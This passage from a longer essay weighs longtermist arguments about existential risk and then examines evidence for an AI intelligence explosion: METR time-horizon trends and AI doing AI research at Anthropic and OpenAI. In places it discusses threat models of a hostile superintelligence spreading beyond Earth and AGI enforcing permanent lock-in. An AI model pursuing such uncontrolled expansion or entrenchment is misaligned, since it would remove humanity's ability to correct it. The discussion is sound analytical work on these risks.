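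A donor's contribution can be tiny even when the whole effort has a good chance of success. Yudkowsky argued that this isn't Pascalian, because any large project that either succeeds or fails can be divided into small contributions. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* compares such contributions to voting. In an election with ten million voters, one person's chance of deciding the result may be between one in a million and one in ten million, but voting can still be worthwhile because a better government would benefit the whole population.

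Someone who ignores small probabilities might still refuse to contribute. Kosonen (2023), in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, responds with the example of an approaching asteroid and many cheap defences, each unlikely to work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100,000 interceptors each have one chance in 20,000 of stopping the asteroid. Together they would succeed more than 99 per cent of the time, but people who applied Buffon's rule to each interceptor separately would launch none. A reader of a *Summary* of Kosonen's paper objected that a utilitarian should care about the difference her own choice makes, since she doesn't control everyone else's. That is a problem for combining utilitarianism with a probability threshold, but not for a government deciding whether to launch all the interceptors.

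Yudkowsky's defence also requires that the whole effort have a reasonable chance of success. In a comment called *PASCAL'S WAGER IS DEFINED BY LOW PROBABILITIES NOT BY LARGE PAYOFFS*, he discussed a recorded talk that estimated four probabilities:

- 80 per cent that AI eventually arrives;
- 80 per cent that it kills us if it has no safeguards;
- 40 per cent that people manage to build safeguards;
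- 30 per cent that current work is the reason they manage it.

Multiplied together, these figures come to between 7 and 8 per cent. Yudkowsky thought some of them too low, but said that a 7 per cent chance of a large payoff was a sane reason to act, as it is for people who start internet companies. He would not take on a long project at odds of 1 in 2,000. Another commenter objected to the 30 per cent, which requires that people live if they fund this organisation and die if they don't. Replacing it with 0.1 per cent lowers the result to about 1 in 4,000, worse than the odds Yudkowsky said he would refuse.

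Yudkowsky later became more pessimistic about technical methods, which makes that condition harder to meet. By his own rule, the case for action now depends on a treaty having a reasonable chance of working.

### When the argument needs future people

The argument can work even if people not yet born don't count, as an invented example shows. Suppose a programme would cut the chance of human extinction by 0.01 percentage points, say from 10 per cent to 9.99 per cent. Among the eight billion people now alive, that saves 800,000 lives in expectation. By the figures in the summary of Kosonen's paper, malaria nets save 2.5 lives for every $10,000, so saving 800,000 people with nets would cost $3.2 billion. If the programme costs less than that, it does more good per dollar than the nets.

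Real programmes may not be that cheap. Kosonen made the deliberately cautious assumptions that AI has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing extinction in the next hundred years and that $1 billion would remove one-hundredth of that risk. The table uses her method but varies both assumptions, and shows the expected number of living people saved per $10,000.

| Chance that AI causes extinction | If $1 billion removes 1% of the risk | If $1 billion removes 0.01% of the risk |
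|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8 lives | 0.008 lives |
| 5% | 40 lives | 0.4 lives |
| 90% | 720 lives | 7 lives |

Nets are the better choice wherever the figure is below 2.5. On Kosonen's own assumptions, counting only people alive now favours nets, but AI safety comes out ahead if humanity lasts just another 265 years. At 5 per cent, the median expert estimate she cites, people alive now are enough to justify choosing AI safety if the money works as well as she supposes, but not if it is a hundred times less effective. The comparison is rough, because it treats all deaths as equal and ignores that some people now alive would die of other causes before the catastrophe. Nobody has measured how much risk a billion dollars removes, and it could be very little if the problem is as hard as Yudkowsky thinks.

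The case for reducing other dangers depends much more on future generations. Kosonen estimated that spending $10,000 on preventing pandemics lowers the risk of extinction this century by one part in 50 trillion, which saves an expected 0.00016 lives or so among people alive today. Pandemic prevention does more good than malaria nets if humanity lasts a million years, and asteroid detection does if humanity lasts a billion. Neither comparison assumes that humanity settles other galaxies, but both depend on caring about distant descendants. Tarsney (2023), who modelled how hard it is to influence the distant future predictably, found that the case for longtermism looks robust for people willing to act on minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs, and mixed for people who aren't.

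Bostrom's stronger claims, such as that safety is worth millions of years of delay, also need the far-future figures. Yudkowsky's case against building superintelligence doesn't need them, though he has used them. In the comment where he rejected Pascalian reasoning, he also called seven billion a "stupidly low number" for the lives at stake, and wrote that existential risk outranks every other cause because of the value of future galaxies rather than the value of people alive now.

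## Does lowering risk this century secure the far future?

Preventing an existential catastrophe this century gives humanity a chance to face the next century, which will have dangers of its own. Bostrom calculates as if humanity either suffers such a catastrophe or escapes it for good. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* (2023) that continuing danger in later centuries makes prevention far less valuable than Bostrom claims. Researchers at the organisation Forethought object instead, in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), that a civilisation could last for a billion years and still waste much of what it had. Both objections grant that future people count as much as we do.

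### Why a high risk makes prevention worth less

Thorstad accepts the total view and expected value for the sake of argument, so nobody can answer him by defending Bostrom's moral premises. He starts from a simple model, which he credits to Toby Ord. Every century of human life has the same value *v*, every century carries the same risk of extinction *r*, and nothing of value happens after extinction. Humanity gets through one century with probability 1 − *r*, through two with probability (1 − *r*)², and so on, so the expected value of the future is

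*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

At a risk of 20 per cent a century, about the level that Bostrom's experts reported, this comes to 4*v*, because humanity can expect four more centuries. At 0.1 per cent, it can expect 999.

Now suppose that somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves later risks alone. The chance of surviving the century rises by *f* × *r*. Survivors gain the value of this century and then face the same future as before, which is worth *v* + *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, or *v*/*r*. The gain is therefore

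*f* × *r* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

Cutting this century's risk by a given fraction is worth the same however high the risk is. A higher risk in every century gives people more to prevent now, but it also shortens the future that survivors can expect, and the two effects balance exactly. Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life, whether the risk falls from 20 to 10 per cent or from 2 to 1 per cent. Eliminating it altogether is worth only one century.

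In Thorstad's model, lowering this century's risk by a given number of percentage points is worth less when the risk is higher. If *v* is the value of one century, a reduction of a tenth of a percentage point is worth 0.5*v* when the risk is 0.2 per cent, but only 0.005*v* when it is 20 per cent. Bostrom's smallest estimate assumed a billion people on Earth each century, and he valued a reduction of a millionth of a percentage point at a hundred million lives. In Thorstad's model, the same reduction is worth 50 lives if the risk is 20 per cent.

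A steady risk of extinction works like a discount rate. Someone who values a life in the year 3000 as much as a life today must still allow for the chance that nobody will be alive then, and a risk of 20 per cent a century amounts to a discount of about 0.22 per cent a year. In *The Paradox of Doom*, the economists Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue that this risk makes people less patient. Individual mortality reduces patience less, because parents can save for children who will outlive them, but extinction would kill the children too. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the more people believe in the danger, the less incentive they have to invest in avoiding it. Their basic model treats the risk as fixed, so they infer this conclusion about prevention from people's general impatience.

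One century of human life is still worth a great deal. Cutting a 20 per cent risk by a tenth would be worth a tenth of the value of everyone's lives this century. Thorstad agrees that prevention may be valuable and denies only that it is astronomically valuable. Yudkowsky's case is largely unaffected, because the deaths of eight billion living people are enough to support it.

Future centuries might also be better or more crowded than ours. Thorstad tried making the value of a century rise in proportion to the number of centuries elapsed, to its square, or to its cube. Cubic growth roughly fits a civilisation that spreads through space in every direction at a steady speed. The table shows the value of a 10 per cent cut in this century's risk, measured in centuries like the present one.

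| Growth in value | Risk of 20% a century | 2% | 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Linear | 0.5 | 5 | 50 |
| Quadratic | 4.5 | 495 | 49,950 |
| Cubic | 60.5 | 73,505 | 75 million |

Growth strengthens the case for reducing risk far more for optimists about survival than for pessimists. But none of these growth patterns includes the sudden jump that Bostrom's digital minds would bring. One commenter on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, an online version of Thorstad's argument, guessed from the Sun's unused energy that a mature civilisation might achieve at least a billion times as much value per century as ours. If that jump came next century, cutting a 20 per cent risk by a tenth would be worth about 80 million centuries like ours, even if the risk never fell afterwards. Thorstad said he hadn't considered this pattern and encouraged the commenter to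 model it. His result is therefore most secure if the future stays roughly the size of the present.

### When the danger might end

Thorstad thinks the best way to restore the astronomical figures is the "time of perils" hypothesis, that existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity gets through this period. The astronomer Carl Sagan popularised the idea. If the perilous period lasts *N* centuries, nearly all the value of cutting this century's risk comes from the term

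*f* × *r* × (1 − *r*)^(*N* − 1) × *V*,

where *V* is the value of the safe future that follows. A long peril makes (1 − *r*)^(*N* − 1) tiny, and a risk that stays moderate afterwards makes *V* small, so the hypothesis needs a short peril and a steep fall. With a risk of 20 per cent during the peril, a 10 per cent cut this century is worth the following number of centuries.

| Risk per century afterwards | Peril lasts 2 centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
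|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3 | 0.1 |

For humanity to expect Bostrom's billion years on Earth, the risk would later have to fall to about one in ten million per century. If that happened after two dangerous centuries, the same reduction in this century's risk would add 160,000 centuries to humanity's expected future.

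Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20 per cent chance of dying each day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first should do almost anything to survive until Monday. The second has less than one chance in 10³⁵ of surviving the year, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wise enough to end the danger, but Thorstad finds few details of how this would work. He considers what would happen if the world's countries acted as one. A world government would protect at most twenty times as many people as a country with 5 per cent of the world's population, so the number of people protected would give it at most twenty times the reason to act. That would be a real improvement, but the hypothesis that the danger will end requires a far larger one.

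Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids and supervolcanoes. But Ord estimates the risk from natural dangers this century at about one in ten thousand, and the total risk at one in six. An engineered disease could reach Mars by ship, and a hostile superintelligence could presumably get there too. The distances between stars might protect a much wider civilisation, but spreading that far would take many millennia. By then, at a risk of 20 per cent a century, a catastrophe would almost certainly have happened.

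Economists argue more precisely that as people get richer, each extra purchase matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they become willing to spend more on safety. Risk could therefore rise with development and then fall, as some economists think pollution does. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve". They add that faster progress can lower the total danger because people spend less time at each dangerous stage. In the abstract of a later version, which appeared in Marginal Revolution's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), they argue more strongly that if any risky technology already exists, stagnation isn't safe, and the rate of progress that minimises risk "is typically positive and may easily be high". Faster progress would then be a way to reduce risk, an exception Bostrom had always allowed.

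Thorstad considers an earlier version by Aschenbrenner alone among the best arguments for a time of perils. But he objects that it attributes the danger to consumption, whereas most pessimists attribute it to new technology. Safety research can also be dangerous. A device for deflecting asteroids could push one towards the Earth, and Ord thinks developing such devices would be a bad idea. The model's favourable result also requires societies to spend the right amount on safety, which they have little incentive to do when most of the benefit goes to other countries and later generations.

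### Superintelligence as the way out

Longtermists most often reply to Thorstad that an aligned superintelligence gives reason for hope. It might detect a new disease before it spread, prevent wars and stop anyone from building a hostile rival. Bostrom has long presented superintelligence as a protection against other dangers. Thorstad sets this possibility aside in a footnote because he thought it raised too many questions for one paper, and he has criticised the idea of a Singularity separately.

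The Singularity is therefore a priority both because it is the largest single danger on Ord's list and because it is a leading reason to believe that existential danger will ever end. Someone who considers superintelligence a fantasy, as Adam Becker does, would reject both reasons. Someone who thinks it is possible but almost impossible to align would accept the first and mostly reject the second. If superintelligence were permanently banned, people would have to find some other protection against engineered diseases and nuclear war, so longtermists have a further reason to want any ban to be temporary, as Yudkowsky does.

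In *Extinction risk and longtermism*, Matthew Rendall argues that a constant risk is the wrong model. The Stern Review's assumed risk of 0.1 per cent a year gives humanity less than one chance in 22,000 of lasting ten thousand years, which he finds far too pessimistic. He cites another economist who thinks Stern's figure is at least ten times too high. A risk of 0.01 per cent a year would give humanity a 37 per cent chance of lasting that long. If we give the two rates equal credence, the chance is the average of the two results, or about 18 per cent. When we are unsure how high the risk is, the lower estimates account for most of the chance of long-term survival, because humanity is unlikely to last that long under the higher ones.

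Rendall also distinguishes risks such as nuclear war, which people run for as long as they remain in some situation, from risks they run once, while passing from one situation to another. He puts superintelligence mostly in the second class. Suppose that its arrival carries a 50 per cent risk of extinction, that it has a one-in-three chance of arriving this century, and that nothing else threatens humanity. This century's risk is then about 17 per cent, almost exactly Ord's figure, yet humanity has an even chance of lasting indefinitely. Sceptics reply that nuclear weapons also arrived once and left a permanent danger behind them. Superintelligence could do the same if dangerous systems remained easy to build and no benign system could stop them.

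A longtermist doesn't need to be confident that the danger will end. Rendall puts the chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival at 5 or 10 per cent. At 5 per cent, the expected number of future lives on Earth alone is 5 × 10¹⁴, and lowering the risk by Bostrom's millionth of a percentage point is worth five million lives. That is a twentieth of Bostrom's figure, but a hundred thousand times the 50 lives in Thorstad's model. When a reader asked why he chose 5 per cent and not 0.5 or 50, Rendall called it "just my subjective judgement", though he was fairly confident 0.5 per cent was too low.

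Thorstad has answered that such concessions add up. He suggests that uncertainty about the time of perils might reduce longtermists' estimates by three to ten orders of magnitude, and that doubts about ethics and about whether the future will be good will reduce them further. Reducing Bostrom's hundred million lives by ten orders of magnitude leaves less than one life. His figure of 10⁵² digital lives would still be huge after the same reduction, but it is the least certain of his estimates, and relying on it moves the case back towards the tiny probabilities and enormous payoffs that many people distrust.

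### Three corrections to the arithmetic

In a companion paper, *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) examines particular calculations, first distinguishing the risk in one century from the cumulative risk over all of them. Bostrom considers raising humanity's chance of lasting a billion years by 10⁻⁸, which sounds small, but lasting that long means surviving ten million centuries in a row. For even a 10⁻⁸ chance of that, the average risk per century must be below about two in a million, roughly a hundred thousand times lower than the 15 to 20 per cent many longtermists estimate for this century. People alive now can influence the risk in their own century and perhaps the next few, but they can't make their remote descendants careful. If one century carries a 10 per cent risk, a hundred thousand others would have to carry none to bring the average down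 to one in a million.

Ord agrees that people must lower the risk and then keep it low. He suggests a constitution for humanity committing each generation to its share of a limited risk budget. Bostrom could add that he never meant his 10⁻⁸ as a promise about the next ten million centuries, because he expects a mature civilisation to be safe. So this correction reopens the disagreement about whether the peril will end.

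Thorstad's next correction concerns background risk, the chance that something else kills the people you have saved. He reworked a well-known estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who imagined spending $250 billion to cut the risk of biological extinction by 1 per cent in every century. They assumed that ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years, and used three methods to estimate how often biological disasters would occur. The table shows the cost of each year of life saved, first as they calculated it and then with Thorstad's changes, assuming a total existential risk of 20 per cent a century.

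| Estimate of biological risk per century | Original cost | With background risk | If the spending also affects only this century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% to 2% | $0.13–5 | $50–200 | $250–1,000 |
| 0.005% to 0.014% | $18–50 | $7,100–20,000 | $35,000–100,000 |
| 0.00016% to 0.008% | $31–1,600 | $12,500–625,000 | $60,000–3.1 million |

Thorstad uses $100 per year of life as a benchmark for good global health charities, and after both changes every estimate in the table is higher than that. The size of the change depends on the assumed total risk of 20 per cent. If the total risk is 1 per cent, preventing biological disasters in every century costs about as much per year of life as Millett and Snyder-Beattie calculated from their two lower estimates of the danger, but a programme that affects only this century still looks expensive.

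The remaining correction is to the number of future people, which longtermists usually estimate from how many a planet or galaxy could hold. Demographers instead consider how many children people will have. In most rich countries women have had fewer than two children each for decades, and fertility is falling elsewhere. Thorstad cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears that only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born if the world settles at 1.66 births per woman. William MacAskill estimated 5 × 10¹⁶ for a future on Earth, about two million times as many.

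Fertility might recover if groups with large families come to make up more of the population, or if machines make it easier to raise children. Thorstad doubts both, because fertility is falling even in the most fertile groups and labour-saving machines haven't raised it so far. But a trend of about sixty years is weak evidence about the next million years, and a longtermist can again argue from a modest probability. If there is a 1 per cent chance that people fill the Earth for as long as MacAskill supposes, the expected number of future lives is still 5 × 10¹⁴.

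Even with space travel, the case for spending on survival depends on a low risk of extinction. Tarsney modelled a civilisation that spreads at a tenth of the speed of light, and found that spending on survival is better than spending on global health if the risk is below about 1.3 per cent a century. Thorstad thought settlers would stop to fill each new planet before moving on. He allowed them a thousand years for each five light-years, which lowered the threshold to about 0.15 per cent a century.

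These corrections matter most for futures populated by ordinary human beings. Even at a 20 per cent risk, Thorstad's table gives 4 × 10²⁵ expected lives for a galaxy full of people, so for the largest futures he relies on the claim that nobody will fill the galaxy. His projections leave out digital minds, which make up most of Bostrom's largest estimate, and he admits that such minds might be programmed to multiply in a way that people are not.

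### A future can survive and still go wrong

Maxipok, Bostrom's rule of maximising the chance of an outcome without existential catastrophe, gives no credit for making a surviving civilisation better. *Beyond Existential Risk* separates the two kinds of benefit. Let *P* be the probability of avoiding catastrophe and *K* the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. An action that changes *P*₀ to *P*₁ and *K*₀ to *K*₁ produces a total gain of

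(*P*₁ − *P*₀)*K*₀ + *P*₁(*K*₁ − *K*₀).

The part before the plus sign is the action's "existential impact", and the rest is its "trajectory impact".

The paper illustrates the difference with a choice about world government. In the example, there is a 1 per cent chance that terrorists will use their weapons to kill everyone this century. A strong world government would reduce that chance to zero, but it would also make every later age 5 per cent worse by suppressing diversity and entrenching authoritarian control. The government's existential impact is a gain of 1 per cent of *K*₀ and its trajectory impact is a loss of 5 per cent, so the world is 4 per cent worse off. Someone following maxipok would still choose the government. Maxipok would give the right answer if the original risk were above 5 per cent, so in practice people would need to estimate both the risk and the loss. In *Shaping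 humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord offers a way to compare them by drawing the value of humanity over time as a curve and measuring how much an action changes the area under it.

Bostrom thought the concept of existential risk was most useful if nearly all likely futures are either very good or very bad. The Forethought researchers examine three reasons to expect this split.

One argument is that any decent civilisation would improve until it was nearly ideal, because people would discover what is good and become rich enough to pursue it. But an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or refuse to listen to arguments that could change his mind. Vast wealth doesn't guarantee good aims either, since people might spend it on living longer, outdoing one another, or building more and more temples to a favourite god.

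Another is that value has a ceiling that most surviving civilisations would come close to. If a hundred billion people were living in freedom, peace and happiness on an unspoilt Earth, few of us would accept a 99.9 per cent risk of extinction for a small chance of something better still. But the ceiling has to be in a narrow range, low enough for most futures to come near it yet far enough above the present for the long term to matter so much.

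The last is that the best possible use of matter and energy may be thousands of times better than any ordinary use, which would make every other future nearly worthless in comparison. The researchers are undecided about this, but they point out that even if it is true, different groups may control different parts of space. If a third of them chose the best use, the future would have about a third of its possible value, somewhere between worthless and excellent.

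Maxipok might still be good advice if the effects of everything except catastrophes faded with time, as those of most wars and dynasties have. The Forethought researchers think this century may be different because of "lock-in", in which civilisation enters a state it is extremely unlikely ever to leave. They consider this at least as likely as extinction. An artificial general intelligence, meaning an AI with the full range of human mental abilities, could enforce a constitution indefinitely by copying itself exactly, keeping backups and checking its goals against the originals. Settlers in space might also keep whatever they first claimed, if star systems are easier to defend than to attack. The researchers therefore want people to delay or improve decisions that could cause lock-in, for instance by adding expiry dates to treaties about space and the rights of digital minds.

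Their argument is hard to reconcile with Thorstad's. If the risk stays at 20 per cent a century, a lasting 5 per cent improvement is worth only a fifth of a century like ours, because the expected future is so short. But if machines can preserve a constitution for ever, they can probably preserve safeguards against extinction too, which would end the time of perils. A stronger case for lock-in therefore weakens the case for a constant risk.

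### Effects that nobody can foresee

Improving the far future also requires knowing whether an action will make it better or worse. A driver might run over the future founder of a world government, or her chief opponent, and the government might have been a bad one anyway. Philosophers call this uncertainty about long-term effects "cluelessness". A milder example is Bostrom's secretary, whose helpful mailing list might make dangerous AI arrive sooner.

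Longtermists hope that preventing extinction avoids the problem of predicting the distant future. We can identify a dangerous virus today, and if the future is likely to be good, we don't need to know its details to want it to happen. This is a good reply for some risks, and it gives maxipok an advantage over other attempts to improve the distant future. Nobody knows, for example, whether a world government would make later ages 5 per cent worse or 5 per cent better. But Thorstad observes that careful people had overlooked three factors, and that correcting for them changed some estimates more than a thousandfold, so they have probably overlooked others. His corrections all lower the estimated value of preventing extinction, but further corrections might raise it.

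### A larger future may contain more suffering

Longtermists also assume that the future will be good on balance. People who give special weight to suffering have reason to doubt this, because a civilisation that fills the galaxy has room for far more misery than one that stays on Earth. If they give suffering enough weight, they should hope that civilisation stays small.

The problem gets worse if value has a ceiling. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a solar system that will soon be full of beings in agony. A technology could be used that will either end civilisation painlessly before the agony begins or create ten times as many victims. If ten times as many victims is ten times as bad, a decision-maker should use the technology only if the chance of the painless end is above 90 per cent. Most of us feel that misery keeps getting worse as it spreads, even if we think happiness has a limit.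 About 10²² star systems are within reach. If a happy Earth is close to the best possible outcome, human survival is bad in expectation when the chance that somebody fills all those systems with suffering is more than about one in 10²².

The Forethought researchers use this to argue against the ceiling and do not recommend extinction. They expect some people in the future to try to do as much good as possible, and far fewer to try to do as much harm as possible. On the total view, which weighs happiness against suffering without a ceiling, that would be a reason to want a large future. People who fear futures full of suffering can try to prevent them directly, for example by securing legal protection for digital minds before anyone creates them in large numbers.

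## Is AI heading for an intelligence explosion?

The case for making the Singularity a priority requires AI to surpass people in the abilities that bring power, such as science, engineering and strategy, within a period that present choices can affect. Steady progress to that level over thirty years would be enough, so machine intelligence doesn't have to grow without limit, or even grow faster and faster.

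An explosion would still matter, because it would leave less time to notice and correct mistakes. The evidence bears on three claims, each of which could be true without the next: AI is improving fast, AI is doing the research that improves AI, and this loop will keep accelerating with little further help from people.

### Chalmers's argument

The philosopher David Chalmers gives the most careful statement of the argument for an explosion. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an ordinary person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one that is as far above the most intelligent person as that person is above a mouse. He then reasons as follows.

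1. Before long, there will be AI.
2. Soon after there is AI, there will be AI+.
3. Soon after there is AI+, there will be AI++.
4. So there will be AI++.

Each premise applies only "absent defeaters", such as a war or a decision to stop. *The Singularity* also defines its timing loosely, so "before long" can mean within centuries and "soon after" within decades. Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, but thought it more likely than not by 2100.

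He supported the first premise by arguing that if evolution could produce human intelligence without foresight, engineers should eventually be able to do it on purpose. The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. Having a baby creates a human-level mind but doesn't show anyone how to create a better one, whereas a team that writes or trains a program can usually keep improving it.

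The third premise rests on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that a more intelligent designer can design proportionally more intelligent systems. Suppose each generation of machines is 10 per cent better than the last. A thousandfold improvement takes 73 generations, or about 36 years if each generation takes six months. This is steady exponential growth, and it becomes an explosion only if the generations get shorter or the improvements get larger. Steady growth would still easily be enough to support the priority claim, since people would be far behind well before the 73rd generation.

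### One machine or a whole economy?

Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about the third premise on Overcoming Bias in 2008. Yudkowsky thought a single project's machine might go from unimpressive to dominant in weeks or even hours, before any rival could catch up. He based this on human evolution, since a human brain is only three or four times as large as a chimpanzee's and built on much the same plan, yet humans went to the Moon. He also thought history was a poor guide, because no earlier inventor had been able to redesign their own mind.

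Hanson replied that even great advances usually consist of many small improvements, spread across organisations that copy and trade with one another. To get far ahead of everyone else, one machine would have to out-invent the rest of the world combined. He did think growth could become much faster. It had jumped when farming began and again with industry, and he calculated that another such jump might have the world economy doubling every few weeks. But he expected the whole economy to speed up together, probably through computer copies of human brains.

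Hanson seems closer to right about how AI has developed so far. Several large companies have built comparable systems over years of public progress, at enormous cost, and no small laboratory has suddenly produced a machine that far surpassed the rest. Yudkowsky seems closer on the method, since fairly simple general methods have produced systems that write, program and do mathematics, whereas Hanson expected intelligence to depend on a great mass of separately acquired knowledge and skills. Yudkowsky has since said that events went further in his direction than he had expected, because the gains were so large before any machine redesigned itself. That is true, but it also means that people have had years of warning he didn't expect.

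Hanson's forecasting method has done badly. He used to ask AI researchers how much of the distance to human ability their specialities had covered in twenty years. The usual answer was 5 to 10 per cent, which implied that reaching human ability would take another two to four centuries.

The web developer Maciej Cegłowski gave an entertaining sceptical talk, "Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People", in 2016. He questioned whether intelligence brings power, pointing out that Stephen Hawking could not have made an unwilling cat get into its carrier. He also questioned whether a machine could improve itself. A brain surgeon can't find the part of her own brain that is good at surgery and enlarge it, and he argued that a machine's abilities might be just as hard to separate. He added that AI was succeeding because researchers trained simple networks on huge amounts of data, not because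 it was rewriting itself.

Cegłowski was right about the data and the networks, and developers still train AI that way. But a machine doesn't have to modify its own network. It can write the code, run the experiments and check the training for its successor, much as a human researcher would, and this is now happening.

### How fast AI is improving

The most widely used measure of progress is the "time horizon" devised by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how often a model completes each one. It then fits a curve of success against task length, and the horizon is the length at which the model succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) estimated that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, which means it slightly more than tripled each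 year.

The pace has since increased. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or roughly a tenfold increase each year. The longest horizon rose from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours by November 2026, with the later figure measured on a new set of harder tasks.

The trend in AI time horizons is more reliable than the estimate for any one model. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) described a model with an estimated horizon of 12 hours and a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 5 to 66 hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. This changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent, but a systematic error in the human times could more than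 double or halve the horizons. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks taking people 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so a model can go from 3 minutes to 30 far more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

A larger doubt is what kind of work the tasks represent. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria that a computer can check. Such tasks are also the easiest to train on, because developers can automatically reward a model for getting them right. The research group Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, and warned that the acceleration might not extend to work that is harder to check.

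Results from real work are less impressive. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that agents at OpenAI completed 46 per cent of research tasks that take two to four hours, but failed three-quarters of complex coding tasks in one area. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates of the length of task that models can complete 80 per cent of the time. Estimates extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as what OpenAI observed in its own work, and 41 times as long as what Google observed. Some of that gap may arise because some real requests are vague or impossible, which is not the model's fault, but a company that wants to automate research has to deal with vague requests too.

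Judgement seems to be AI models' main weakness. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers find judgement harder to train by rewarding success, because success in work such as choosing a new research direction is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

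These are serious shortcomings in a researcher, but such tests measure ability at one moment and don't show how quickly the gap will close. Naam has some evidence on that, though it covers only four months at one company. He found that the length of real tasks OpenAI's agents could handle grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied.

### How much AI research AI does

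Anthropic estimated in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to judge who had led it, so the exact percentage should be treated with some caution, though these limitations are less likely to explain the size of the increase.

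OpenAI described a similar change in *Research acceleration* (2026), where it announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People at OpenAI still choose the research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

If AI does a quarter of the research work, progress doesn't become a quarter faster, because researchers also have to wait for experiments to run on scarce computers. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that staff would have to work about five times as fast to double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic had implied that the speed-up needed was about ten times what it was observing, or something like fortyfold. Any forecast of an intelligence explosion depends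 on the speed-up needed, and these two estimates of it differ by a factor of about eight.

METR tried to measure the pace directly by spending eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing employees and studying internal data, including scores for unreleased models. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. If so, the pace without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times the old one.

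The public can't check this properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, because it said the evidence could help competitors. The published figures also vary. The best estimate from benchmark scores was 1.9 times the old rate for Anthropic alone, but only 1.4 times for all developers together, which is still a speedup.

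### Why the loop might stall

The main philosophical case against an explosion is by David Thorstad, who also argued that continuing danger makes preventing extinction less valuable. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he granted that machines may reach human level but denied that their intelligence would then keep growing at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude beyond ours. He thought such an extraordinary claim needed extraordinary evidence, and he gave four further reasons for doubt.

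One reason to doubt an intelligence explosion is that good ideas get harder to find. After adjusting for inflation, a billion dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell eighteenfold, and chips kept improving only because companies spent vastly more on research. Machines would face the same difficulty, because the problems themselves get harder, whoever works on them.

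Whether the growing difficulty of finding ideas prevents an intelligence explosion depends on whether machines' research ability grows faster than the work needed for each further improvement. Suppose a machine that is twice as good at research does twice as much work in the same time. If each doubling of ability takes 1.5 times as much work as the one before, it takes three-quarters as long. With a first doubling of one year, any number of doublings would fit into four years, until something else got in the way. If each doubling takes three times as much work, it takes 50% longer than the one before, and progress slows down. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no strong diminishing returns at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis.

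Thorstad's next reason is bottlenecks. If people can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but not the last tenth, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude came to write so much code that the people reviewing it at Anthropic couldn't keep up. Such bottlenecks are a good reason to expect much less than a thousandfold acceleration. But they do little to weaken the priority claim, because research that ran ten times faster would still fit a decade of progress into a year, and AI might also learn to do the reviewing.

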